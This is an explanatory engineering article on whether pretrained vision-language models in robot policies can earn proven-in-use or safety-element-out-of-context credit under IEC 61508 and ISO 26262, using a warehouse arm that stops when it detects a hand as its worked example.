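# Proven-in-use and safety-element-out-of-context claims for vision-language models in robots

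## Robots, pretrained models and the rules for reusing software

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people from being hurt, such as the circuit that stops a press when somebody opens its gate, or the valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. Its main international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which is derived from it. Both standards let a manufacturer reuse existing software, and under certain conditions both give credit for a good record in earlier service. Robot makers have begun to build control programs around a kind of neural network that very many people already use, mostly to chat and to ask about pictures. This raises the question of whether a good record in chat can count in a robot's safety assessment.

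### The model and the arm

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What is on the stove?", it might answer "a saucepan". An image encoder converts each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model uses those lists and the question to generate the reply piece by piece. Developers train both parts on captioned pictures and text from the internet. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit these examples, so developers don't write rules for recognising a saucepan.

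A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of policies built from vision-language models, describes a common design with three parts: a visual encoder, a large language model, and an action decoder that converts the language model's output into motor commands. The encoder and language model first learn from web data. Developers then fine-tune them, training them further on a narrower set of examples, in this case recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person at the controls. One important collection of these recordings, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Fine-tuning teaches the network to imitate the demonstrator by raising the probability of the action the demonstrator took, given what the cameras showed.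 Li and colleagues report that developers usually freeze the visual encoder or adjust it only lightly, to keep what it learned from the web.

A policy's backbone is the pretrained VLM, or part of one, that developers build the policy around. Fine-tuning leaves some of the backbone unchanged or nearly unchanged, so a robot maker can at least begin to argue that the robot contains software with a history of use.

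For example, a warehouse arm might lift parcels from a bin onto a conveyor while a worker on the other side of the bin straightens parcels by hand. The arm's maker downloaded a VLM, fine-tuned it on demonstrations of picking, and mounted cameras above the bin. The model could already describe hands in photographs before it was used in a robot, and the cameras cover the workspace, so the maker considers also using the fine-tuned policy to detect hands and stop the arm.

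### Safety functions and their levels

That extra job is a safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety-related systems, uses the IEC 61508 definition, a function meant to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to one particular hazardous event. Here the event is the arm striking a hand, and the safe state is the arm standing still. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, divides a machine's safety function into detection, processing and switching. On the arm, the cameras would detect, the network would process, and the drive electronics would switch off the motion. If any of the three fails, the hand is unprotected.

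The designer has to specify both what a safety function does and how dependably it does it. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that should open within 2 seconds when a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, with a required safety integrity level (SIL) of 2. The SIL scale runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and a risk assessment determines the level required. Because a SIL applies to the whole safety function, a neural network cannot, strictly speaking, be SIL 2 itself, only suitable for use in a SIL 2 function.

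For functions in frequent or continuous use, IEC 61508 ties each level to an average frequency of dangerous failure, meaning a failure that stops the function from doing its job. The rates below are from the standard, as reproduced in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, and the running times are calculated from them by division. Machinery builders often use the performance levels (PL) a to e of ISO 13849 instead. The last column matches these to the IEC 61508 levels, following *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association.

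| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit as one failure in | PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years of non-stop running | c |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | none |

The match between PL and SIL is rough. PL b has no SIL in ZVEI's table, although its range of failure rates lies inside that of SIL 1. ISO 26262 uses a separate scale for road vehicles, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers assign an ASIL by asking how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. There is no official conversion between ASIL and SIL.

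The robot standard ISO 10218 is a starting point for the arm. Its 2025 edition lists the safety functions of a robot installation with a default level for each, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from the machinery-compliance consultancy IBF Solutions. The default is PL d or SIL 2 for a protective stop, which halts the hazardous movements that a protective device guards against, and PL c or SIL 1 for an emergency stop. A designer may depart from the defaults but must then do a more thorough risk assessment and more paperwork. The edition has had legal weight in Europe since September 2026, when the EU listed it as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive. Stopping for a hand is a protective stop, so the arm's maker should expect to need SIL 2, which means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

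The model has to meet that figure only if it carries part of the safety function. ISO/IEC distinguish AI inside a safety function from ordinary safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. If the maker fits a safety-rated laser scanner that cuts power to the drives whenever anything enters the bin area, a working scanner keeps the worker's hand safe even if the policy misreads every image. The backbone then needs no safety credit, and its years of use in chat are irrelevant to the assessment.

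This is the easier design to defend, and many makers will choose it. But the scanner cannot distinguish a hand from a parcel, so an arm that shares a bin with a worker stops for everything and does little work. A model that recognises hands would let it keep moving. In intermediate designs, the scanner stays but the policy decides when to mute it, or the policy sets the speed limit according to whether it detects a person. A wrong output can then defeat the protection, so the model is part of the safety function whatever the maker calls it.

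### Random failures and built-in faults

Random hardware failures occur when parts wear out, as when a relay contact welds shut or a chip dies. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from large numbers of similar parts. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or operating procedures, and it recurs until somebody changes that cause. The IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%, so almost two thirds of the primary causes arose before the system entered service. The sample is small, but it helps explain why standards committees looked beyond component failures. Bishop's *SILs and Software* traces the integrity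 levels to the HSE, which introduced them because programmable systems were likely to contain design faults, mostly in software.

Software has only systematic faults, because a program does not wear out. If it fails on a given input, it will fail on that input every time. For example, if the arm's network misses a grey glove against a grey parcel in one image, it will miss the glove whenever it receives that image again. Chat services usually add some randomness when choosing each word, so they may describe the same photograph in two different ways. But the random numbers are then another input, and the weakness has been in the network since training ended.

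*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* gives the standard argument for using statistics to judge software. The program may respond in a fixed way, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its failures do too. Software can therefore have a failure rate. That rate depends on both the program and its mix of inputs, so the same program has a different rate when the mix changes.

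Not every industry accepts the argument. Daniels and Tudor point out that IEC 61508 allows statistical reasoning about software, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, rejects it. Such reasoning also fits poorly with the rest of IEC 61508. Ladkin (2020) explained in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, that the standard deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failure. It instead uses "systematic capability", a non-numerical grade of how suitable an element is for a function at a given SIL.

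### Why standards look at how people developed the software

Because nobody can read a failure rate off a program, standards instead prescribe how developers produce it, with stricter methods for higher safety levels. Developers write safety requirements, break them down into a design, write the code, and then test each stage against the corresponding document, a sequence that engineers draw as a V. The machinery standards that ZVEI describe call for code that is readable, understandable, testable and maintainable, and for independent people to check it. An assessor who finds that the developers met these requirements accepts that they took suitable care for the level in question, but does not measure a failure rate.

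A pretrained model gives such an assessor very little to examine. The company that trained it did not design it for a particular robot arm and wrote no safety requirements for detecting hands. Inspecting the model's internals doesn't help either, because they are just learned numbers, seven billion of them in the openly available robot policy OpenVLA. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a conventional component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component is specified by its training examples, which can never cover every input. It concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because statistical training discounts rare events. ISO and IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not address AI and that some forbid it.

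The arm's maker could carefully document its own fine-tuning but not how the pretrained backbone was developed. Retraining an equivalent backbone from scratch under safety rules would cost far more than most robot makers can spend, and would defeat the purpose of using a pretrained model.

### The ways in for existing software

Reuse is an old problem, and the standards make room for it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification on pre-existing software, starts from the observation that engineers often prefer to adapt existing programs to writing new ones. Three ways in matter for a VLM:

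- Proven in use is a claim that documented past operation of a specific element shows dangerous systematic faults to be unlikely enough, and under IEC 61508 it depends on a close match between the old use and the new.
- Software component qualification is the procedure in ISO 26262 for showing that an existing software component is fit for reuse in a safety-related vehicle system.
- A safety element out of context (SEooC) is an element that a supplier develops to a safety standard before knowing the final system, on stated assumptions that the integrator must later show to hold.

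ISO 26262 also has a proven-in-use argument, but it covers road vehicles. It would apply as written to a driverless van that brings the parcels, while the arm's maker could only borrow its methods. The natural route for the arm is IEC 61508, which permits proven-in-use claims for software only up to SIL 2. The arm needs SIL 2, so this limit does not by itself rule out a claim.

### The case for credit

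A supporter of the claim would begin with how many hours the model has been used. If a million people each used a model for six minutes a day, they would accumulate 100,000 hours of use daily and a million hours in ten days. A single robot arm running continuously would need 114 years to reach a million hours. These numbers are invented, but popular models clearly have at least that many users, and no robot maker's test programme comes close to that many hours.

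The variety of use may matter more than the hours. People send in pictures of hands in gloves, in poor light, or cut off by the edge of the frame. Testers who work from a specification tend to inherit its omissions, and the HSE's figures suggest that many failures begin with omissions and errors in specifications. Users have never seen the specification and act independently of one another, so they are unlikely to all share a test team's blind spot. They have also been doing this for years, which has given the more obvious faults ample time to come to light.

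Another argument for considering evidence from deployment applies to learned components in particular. The National Academies find that the validity of these components rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, above all that the training data varied in every way that matters. If so, evidence from deployment is what an assessor lacks, and a VLM has more of it than almost any other software a robot maker could choose.

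This record may not come from the same network that ends up in the arm, and requests to a chatbot may not resemble images from a camera above a parcel bin closely enough for the chatbot's failure rate to carry over. The failures most dangerous to the worker's hand may also have gone unnoticed or unrecorded.

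## Which models have the long record, and which are in the robots

A proven-in-use claim requires the same, unchanged element in both uses, so the arm's maker must first identify the network in the arm and find out who else has run it. In most published robot policies, the backbone is a fairly small model released for researchers and developers. The networks with very large numbers of users run instead in chat companies' data centres.

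### Usage figures for chat services

ChatGPT has the largest publicly reported audience. OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that the service had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A weekly user is anyone who used the service at least once that week, so the count doesn't measure how long people used it.

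OpenAI has also changed the unit between announcements. In June it claimed a billion monthly users, and in July, CTV News reported, it claimed a billion "active users" without naming a period. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists only the weekly figures, which rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. If use grew steadily between the published points, about half of all the weekly use since November 2023 fell in 2026. The record is very large but young, and each model version has only part of it because OpenAI has replaced the models behind the ChatGPT name several times since 2022.

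Figures for hours of use are harder to find than user counts. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI claimed that people spend four times as much time in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, but that ratio does not give the number of hours. It also said that its programming interface, which other companies' software uses to call its models, handles more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Tokens are the small pieces into which a model divides its input and output, and the total does not separate pictures from text. Mediasat reports that Anthropic, a competitor, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, without separating businesses from individuals.

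An assessor would need the hours of use, the share of requests that included a picture, and the model version that answered each request. These announcements include none of this information. The share with pictures matters most for the arm, because asking ChatGPT to shorten an email doesn't test whether it can recognise a glove.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have a different gap in their record. Their publishers can count downloads but not how much each copy is used. One copy may answer millions of requests or none, and an automated test system may download the same file every night. Publishers also don't see the mistakes the copies make. Among consumer products, apps that describe a blind person's surroundings from a phone camera probably come closest to a robot's view of the world. But any log of their mistakes belongs to the app company and covers whichever model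 the company was using at the time.

### The backbones in robot policies

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) compares 22 policies. Most of the recent ones have between 3 and 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), and a newer group has fewer than one billion. Speed is one reason to keep them small. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, produces about six outputs a second on a high-end desktop graphics card, so a hand moving at one metre per second travels about 17 centimetres between outputs.

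The table lists six policies, roughly oldest first. The OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T entries come mainly from Kadam and Parsa's survey. The other two come from *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card (a short public data sheet on a model), and from *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), a paper on the policy of that name.

| Policy | Backbone and publisher | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
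| OpenVLA (2024) | Prismatic, an academic VLM that joins the image encoders SigLIP (Google) and DINOv2 (Meta) to the language model Llama 2 (Meta) | Fine-tuned the network on 970,000 robot episodes and reused some text tokens as movement commands |
| π0 (2024), Physical Intelligence | PaliGemma, Google | Fine-tuned it on about 10,000 hours of robot data and added a module that generates movements |
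| GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA | Eagle 2.5, NVIDIA | Left the VLM frozen and trained a separate action module |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA | Cosmos-Reason2-2B, NVIDIA, with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL | Fine-tuned part of the VLM and added 20,000 hours of human video to the training data |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (2026), Google DeepMind | Google's small Gemma models for local devices | Trained it on images, text and robot data to output movements instead of text |
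| GigaBrain-0.7 (2026) | PaliGemma 2, Google | Coupled it to a separate module for continuous movements |

The models behind ChatGPT do not appear in the table. OpenAI does not release their weights, so an outside robot maker could not build on them in this way. Google published PaliGemma mainly for others to fine-tune, and SigLIP and DINOv2 are image encoders that cannot hold a conversation.

Robot makers also have a practical reason not to choose a backbone by its popularity, because the one with the best public record might give them a worse arm. GigaBrain-0.7 compared PaliGemma 2 with two newer general-purpose models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, while keeping the policy design fixed. It tested each version on real robots, on tasks that included handling fruit and folding shirts. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only the policy built on PaliGemma 2 ever folded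 a shirt, and larger backbones did not consistently perform better.

Of the mass-market chat model families, Google's Gemini has the closest link to robots. Google built the first Gemini Robotics policy on Gemini 2.0. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest version in November as the company's most capable model of this type. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that only Google's robotics partners can use it, and that a humanoid robot running it sorted metal brackets in two Mercedes-Benz plants with 96% success in a pilot. The policy itself therefore has no public record, regardless of the record of other Gemini models.

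General-purpose models can also enter a robot as planners or supervisors. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans a task and talks to people, then hands the movements to a separate policy. According to Infobae, Google also uses Gemini 4 Argon, a general language model, to supervise a robot's decisions. A supervisor of this kind can in principle be the same network that other people use. Google reports that Argon resisted 99.5% of a set of disguised unsafe commands, against 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, but nobody outside the company has checked these figures. Refusing unsafe commands is also a different task from detecting a hand.

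### When the weights are identical

The maker has the best chance of a proven-in-use claim if the backbone has the same weights in the arm as in public use. This is easy to check with a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. GR00T N1.5 comes close, because NVIDIA kept its Eagle 2.5 backbone frozen during both the main training and later adaptation to particular robots. The drawback is that a frozen VLM cannot fully adapt to controlling a robot, as Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bring Back Language to Actions*.

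A frozen backbone could inherit the record of its own public use, if it has one, but the robot uses the network differently. In chat, the network turns its internal activations into text, and users judge the text. In GR00T N1 and its successors, a separate action module takes the activations directly as input, and no text is produced. Chat users might have found thousands of badly worded captions without learning whether the activations represented the hand correctly, and a fault in the activations may have had no visible effect on the text. The action module has no public record.

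The weights can also change when a model is moved into a robot. OpenVLA occupies 15 gigabytes at about two bytes per weight, and developers often round a model's weights to one byte or half a byte, which is called quantisation, to fit it on a smaller chip. The rounded file has a different checksum, and the network gives slightly different results. Even with the original weights, a different processor can alter the results a little, because it may add numbers in another order and round the sums differently. These changes rarely affect an answer, and the answers they do affect are close calls, such as a grey glove that the model only just recognised. The chat service may also resize photographs or place hidden instructions before the user's question, and the robot maker would have to reproduce both.

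A cleaner design would keep an untouched copy of a public VLM beside the policy and, for each camera frame, ask it whether there is a hand in the bin. The copy would have the same weights and kind of output as in chat, so its use would be nearly the same. The arm would need a second large network on board or a fast connection to the publisher's servers. The first Gemini Robotics ran its backbone in the cloud, and Kadam and Parsa give its total delay as about a quarter of a second, which is a long time when a hand is near a moving gripper.

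The publisher's terms may also rule the design out. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical use, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure somebody. The model otherwise looks like a natural candidate, because developers can rent it over the internet and it outputs text.

### When developers fine-tune the weights

Most of the policies in the table use a backbone whose weights changed during robot training. Aissi and colleagues measured how much of the original ability remains by giving the same tests to PaliGemma and to π0-FAST and π0.5, two policies that other developers had fine-tuned from it. The tests included answering questions about everyday photographs, captioning photographs, answering questions about the state of objects in a robot's surroundings, and simulated manipulation. The team scored captions with ROUGE-L,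 which measures how closely a caption's words and word order match those of captions written by people.

| Test | PaliGemma | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2), % correct | 53.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Captions (COCO), ROUGE-L score | 33.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| Questions about object state (EQA), % correct | 44.4 | 15.5 | 8.8 |
| Simulated object handling (LIBERO-Object), % success | 0 | 88 | 96 |

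Robot training taught the network a new skill but removed most of the skill that people use in chat. π0.5 lost as much as π0-FAST on the photograph questions, although its developers had mixed web pictures and questions into the robot data to prevent this loss.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an even sharper fall on POPE, a test that resembles the arm's problem. It asks a model yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.87% before robot training and 0.04% after it. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so a score this close to zero probably means the model had stopped giving usable yes-or-no answers. Training on an equal mix of ordinary picture questions and robot data did not prevent the decline.

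The low scores could mean that the network no longer recognises things, or only that it can no longer put them into words. The second loss would not harm a hand detector that reads the network's internal calculations, and there is evidence for this second explanation. When Aissi and colleagues asked π0.5 to describe a scene, it produced relevant words such as "Kitchen pan" but could not form a coherent description. *LangForce* (2026) describes a policy built on Qwen3-VL that lost the ability to converse even without a picture in the prompt, which points to damage on the language side. A policy that completes 96% of simulated handling tasks must also still get something useful from its cameras.

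Other results suggest that the network loses knowledge as well. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, its original backbone, on a range of subjects. OpenVLA did much worse on nearly all of them, especially symbolic or abstract ones such as traffic signs, arrows and weather, but it matched Prismatic on colour. If robot training damaged only the ability to write sentences, all the subjects should have suffered about equally. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning erodes knowledge that the robot data do not contain, while colour survives because robots need it to find objects.

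If that hypothesis is correct, fine-tuning the arm's policy on parcel picking could erode its knowledge of human hands. Recordings of this task probably show few hands in the bin, because the person giving the demonstration is usually at the controls. The policy could become very good at picking parcels without anyone noticing the loss.

Developers can limit the damage. Kadam and Parsa describe knowledge insulation, which stops the new action module's training errors from changing the backbone, although the backbone still learns from a simplified version of the movements. *Actions as Language* (2025) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small sets of added weights. The resulting policy lost little of its ability to answer questions about images, while OpenVLA lost a great deal. But the network uses the original and added weights together, so its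 outputs are still those of a changed element, even though the original weights are preserved.

Aissi and colleagues tried to recover the lost abilities after training. They subtracted PaliGemma's weights from those of the fine-tuned policy, split the difference into many components, and learned how much of each one to keep. With π0.5, the merged network scored 48.7% on the photograph questions and 93.3% on simulated object handling, close to the better of the two original networks on each. This suggests one network can have both skills. The result does not support a proven-in-use claim, because the merged weights are a third set that neither chat users nor earlier robots have run.

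Partial fine-tuning leaves more of the network unchanged. In GR00T N1.6, NVIDIA retrained only the top four layers of the VLM along with the action module. The lower layers could have a history of use, but users saw only the complete network's final output. Nobody recorded which layer caused a mistake, so there is no failure rate for the lower layers to apply to the robot.

The arm's maker could still argue that years of public use showed that the original model recognises hands well, and that comparison tests show fine-tuning preserved the skill. The argument is sensible, but its strength depends entirely on the tests. Tests thorough enough to show that the fine-tuned model still behaves like the original on hands are also direct evidence about the fine-tuned model, and the public record adds only a reason to expect a good result.

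### When the models share only a family

A shared family name is the weakest connection between a model with a long record and a model in a robot. The Gemini app, Gemini Robotics ER 2 and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 share a publisher and some technology, but On-Device 2 builds on the small Gemma models and outputs only movements. Google makes it available only to selected testers, so use of the Gemini app adds nothing to its record. Similarly, use of Qwen3-VL does not count as use of GR00T N1.7 just because the two share an architecture. An architecture fixes how the layers connect but not the learned weights.

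Even a much more closely related model can behave differently in ways that matter for safety. Google DeepMind based ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained it on additional data about physical tasks. The company reports that the two models comply with its content rules about equally well, but that ER 2 is significantly better at monitoring human safety. So the failure rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash would be wrong for ER 2 on human safety monitoring, the task that the arm's maker cares about.

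The arm's maker can still use a model family's record to decide what to test. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash model card for ER 2's known limitations, evidently expecting the parent's weaknesses to carry over. If users of a chat model often find that it overlooks gloves or hands cut off by the edge of the frame, the maker has good reason to photograph those cases when testing a related model.

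## Checking the claim against IEC 61508's proven-in-use conditions

The claim is most likely to succeed if an unmodified copy of a public VLM runs beside the policy and checks each frame for hands. This section assumes that the publisher's terms allow this use and that the publisher gives the assessor access to its logs. Both assumptions are generous, but without them the claim would fail before the assessor applied the standard.

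### Three routes for existing software

Clause 7.4.2.12 in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, gives a maker three routes for showing that a pre-existing element is dependable enough to carry out all or part of a safety function. The S in the routes' names stands for "systematic", as in systematic faults.

- Route 1S is compliant development. The element's developers followed the standard's methods for avoiding and controlling faults while they wrote it.
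- Route 2S is proven in use, which relies on records of past operation.
- Route 3S is later assessment. The developers worked under other rules, and somebody now examines the finished element and its documents to show that it is good enough.

On every route, the maker must also provide a safety manual that describes the element precisely enough for an assessor to judge a safety function that depends on it.

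The VLM cannot meet Route 1S because its publisher trained it on web data without safety requirements. Route 3S looks more promising because it is for software that was not developed to the standard, but it calls for a requirements specification, a documented design, and tests and reviews that cover all of the design and code. A reviewer can read the code that runs a VLM, but not the learned weights that determine whether it detects a glove. ISO/IEC similarly distinguish the C++ libraries that execute a network, which engineers can review in the ordinary way, from the learned model, which probably needs something more.

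That leaves Route 2S, whose conditions Part 3 takes from clause 7.4.10 of Part 2. Part 2 deals with complete systems and their hardware, and it excludes software from its scope. The IEC acknowledged this problem in 2016 and published a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1, that restates the conditions for software in a stricter form. The IEC issues technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when a full standard lacks enough support, so the arm's maker could argue that only the older clause is binding.

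The assessor would go through the requirements one at a time. *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), from the 61508 Association, a British industry body, organizes Part 3 into "targets of evaluation" for this purpose.

### The conditions in Part 2

Clause 7.4.10 requires the element to have a clearly restricted and specified function. A program that converts a sensor's voltage into a temperature meets this easily. A VLM accepts any picture and any question, so the maker has to restrict it from outside the model. The arm's software can send the same question with every frame, accept only "yes" or "no", and stop the arm on any other reply.

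The specification takes more work, because "detect hands" leaves open how much of the hand must be visible, in what light, and how quickly the model must answer. ISO/IEC describe the same difficulty with a requirement to detect every pedestrian, since it is hard to list all the forms a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair. As a remedy, they point to existing standards for person-detecting sensors, which define the function in measurable terms, whatever technology the sensor contains. For instance, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a given tolerance. The maker could specify that the arm must receive a stop signal within 200 milliseconds whenever a hand at least 40 pixels wide is in view.

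With that specification, the VLM in the arm would meet the condition, but most of its public use would not count as evidence. The clause limits a claim to the functions that the evidence covers, and people used the model to translate menus, identify plants and write captions. The maker could count only the occasions when someone in effect asked the model whether a picture contained a hand.

The previous conditions of use must also be the same as those in the arm, or sufficiently close. These conditions include every factor that could trigger a systematic fault, such as the inputs, the configuration, the hardware and the people involved. A person with a phone chooses and frames the subject and retakes a blurred photograph, whereas the fixed camera above the bin records whatever passes, including half a glove in mid-movement. When the model gives a silly answer in chat, a person can disregard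 it, but in the arm the answer goes to the drive electronics.

On any ordinary reading of "sufficiently close", the VLM fails this condition. A warehouse that had used the same model for years to check overhead photographs of full bins would have a much better case, because most of these differences would disappear.

Where differences remain, the maker must carry out an impact analysis, using analysis and testing to show that they do not undermine the safety function. With ordinary software, the maker can show much of this by analysis. If a controller moves from a 10-bit sensor to a 12-bit one, an engineer can find every line that reads the sensor and check whether the larger numbers fit. In a neural network, nearly every weight can contribute to the answer, so nobody can trace a change of camera angle to the part it affects. The maker can still test the network on pictures from the bin,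 but those tests must then show almost everything the record was supposed to show.

The evidence must also show that dangerous failures were rare enough in previous use, so someone must have detected and recorded them. Suppose a user photographs an open box and asks what is inside. The model lists three parcels but leaves out the hand at the edge of the picture, and the user is satisfied. That omission would be a dangerous failure in the robot arm, but the chat log contains only an apparently successful answer.

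The publisher could fix part of this by having people mark the hands in stored pictures and compare their marks with the model's answers. That would produce real evidence, but it would amount to a test on users' photographs, and the model's years in service would hardly matter.

### The stricter text for software

IEC TS 61508-3-1, which covers only SIL 1 and SIL 2, requires a detailed match between the documented old use and the planned new use, instead of a judgement that they are "sufficiently close". This suits small programs. For example, a controller that reads two switches and a temperature sorted into ten bands has 40 possible input combinations, and engineers can count how often each one occurred in logs from earlier machines.

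The table compares the main requirements with the untouched VLM in the arm.

| Clause | Requirement | Position of the VLM |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 a | A description that meets Part 3's rules for safety requirements and covers the previous use | The maker can write the requirements, but only the publisher can describe the previous use |
| 4.2 b | Documented execution of all claimed combinations of input data, sequences and timing that will occur in the new use | Fails for camera images |
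| 4.2 c | Compliance with a further clause for combinations outside the claim | Difficult, because the arm would have to recognise them |
| 4.2 d | The same relative frequency of these combinations in old and new use | Fails for chat as a whole |
| 4.2 e | Evidence that the documentation is complete | Doubtful for a chat service and unrealistic for downloaded copies |
| 4.2 f | Analysis and testing of the software together with its hardware | Achievable on the arm |
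| 4.3 a | Identical hardware and demand profiles | Fails if the record comes from data centres |

Images are the main difficulty under 4.2 b. Even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for these models, contains 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Only a tiny fraction of them could occur above a parcel bin, but the camera will practically never produce the same frame twice, because its sensor measures light, an analogue quantity, and every reading includes some noise. The specification warns that a proven-in-use demonstration could be difficult when the input data are analogue, but does not prohibit one. The warning applies to conventional image-processing software as much as to neural networks.

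The IEC recommends partitioning the input data mathematically to identify the combinations. The maker could sort frames by glove colour, lighting, hand position, visible share of the hand, and background. With 6, 5, 8, 4 and 10 categories, there would be 9,600 groups, and a log could show whether each had occurred. In an ordinary program, every temperature in one band usually passes through the same lines of code, so one correct result is good evidence for the whole band. A network, however, can find one grey glove and miss another in the same group because of a crease or shadow that none of the categories describes. The maker would have to test whether the network behaves consistently within each group before treating one correct result as evidence for the whole group.

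Frames that fit no group fall under 4.2 c. Before the arm can handle them differently, another program has to detect them, and that program would then also be part of the safety function.

#### Random choice, sequence and timing

Under the specification, input data include everything that reaches the software, even data the hardware generates internally. The claim would therefore have to cover combinations of pictures and the random numbers that chat services use to choose among probable words. Most robot makers would avoid this by always choosing the most probable word, which makes the output much more repeatable, but the public record comes from models run with random word choice.

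The two settings can fail on different pictures. Suppose a hand is in the bin and the network gives "no" a probability of 55%. If the arm draws six answers at random in a second, the chance that all six are "no" is 0.55⁶, or about 3%. If it always takes the most probable answer, it misses the hand every time until the picture changes. On a clearer picture, where "no" has a probability of 2%, random choice is wrong about once in 50 attempts, while the fixed choice is always right. A failure rate from one setting therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the other. The maker might prefer to read the probability itself and stop the arm whenever "yes" exceeds 1%. That is a sensible, cautious design, but ordinary chat users never saw those probabilities, so the function would have no record from public use.

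The sequence of inputs is easier to control. In a conversation, a model's answer depends on the earlier messages, which are part of its input. The arm's software can clear the history before every frame, and the maker can count as evidence only chats that opened with a picture and a question. Some differences remain, because the IEC notes that hidden internal states can affect a program even when all the documented combinations are the same. For example, chat servers often process several people's requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how a processor rounds its sums.

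Timing has little equivalent in chat. A correct answer that takes five seconds is a dangerous failure in the arm but only a slow reply in chat. The specification describes the usual timing requirement as a range from the shortest to the longest possible execution time. Response times on a public server depend partly on how many other people are using it, so they are a poor guide to the longest time on the arm's own computer.

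#### Frequency and hardware

Under 4.2 d, gloved hands among parcels would have to make up the same share of requests in chat as they do in the bin, and they obviously don't. The maker could select only the chat requests that resemble the bin, in the right proportions, provided that the selection ignored whether the model's answers were correct. Suppose 100 million logged requests included a picture, and one in 10,000 of those showed a hand among parcels from above. The selection would leave 10,000 requests, as many as an arm checking six frames a second makes in 28 minutes. Each request provides more evidence than a frame does, because users' photographs differ from one another far more than successive frames do, but the selection still removes most of the chat log's advantage in scale.

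The hardware requirement in 4.3 a covers the processor, memory, clock and bus behaviour. An operating record from data-centre processors cannot meet it for a computer mounted on the robot. If the robot sent its camera frames to the same data centre, the processor might match, but the network connection would become part of the safety function. A maker could make a stronger case with a record from other robots that used the same computer module and model weights.

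The maker can carry out the tests under 4.2 f. It must set a goal for each test run, record the details, estimate the confidence with which the tests established the goal, and show that this confidence is appropriate. These tests are required in addition to the matching requirements, so good results on the arm cannot replace a missing record.

### An argument for frozen networks

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) take a more favourable view in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components toward accordance with functional*, which compares five ways of bringing learned components into line with safety standards. They consider proven in use acceptable for such components if the software binary and the processor stay exactly the same, the record covers a long period, such as a year or more, and nobody retrains the network.

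Morikawa and Matsubara scored each approach from 0 to 3 on four kinds of cost and difficulty, so lower totals are better. Proven in use and direct measurement of the network's rate of dangerous errors each scored 5. A separate safety monitor, comparable to the arm's laser scanner, scored 7, as did an assessment of the training process. Three or more redundant networks scored 11. Proven in use did well because it needs no extra hardware and little work beyond recording data, but it received the worst mark for retraining. The scores are rough judgements, and Morikawa and Matsubara ultimately favoured process assessment and error measurement.

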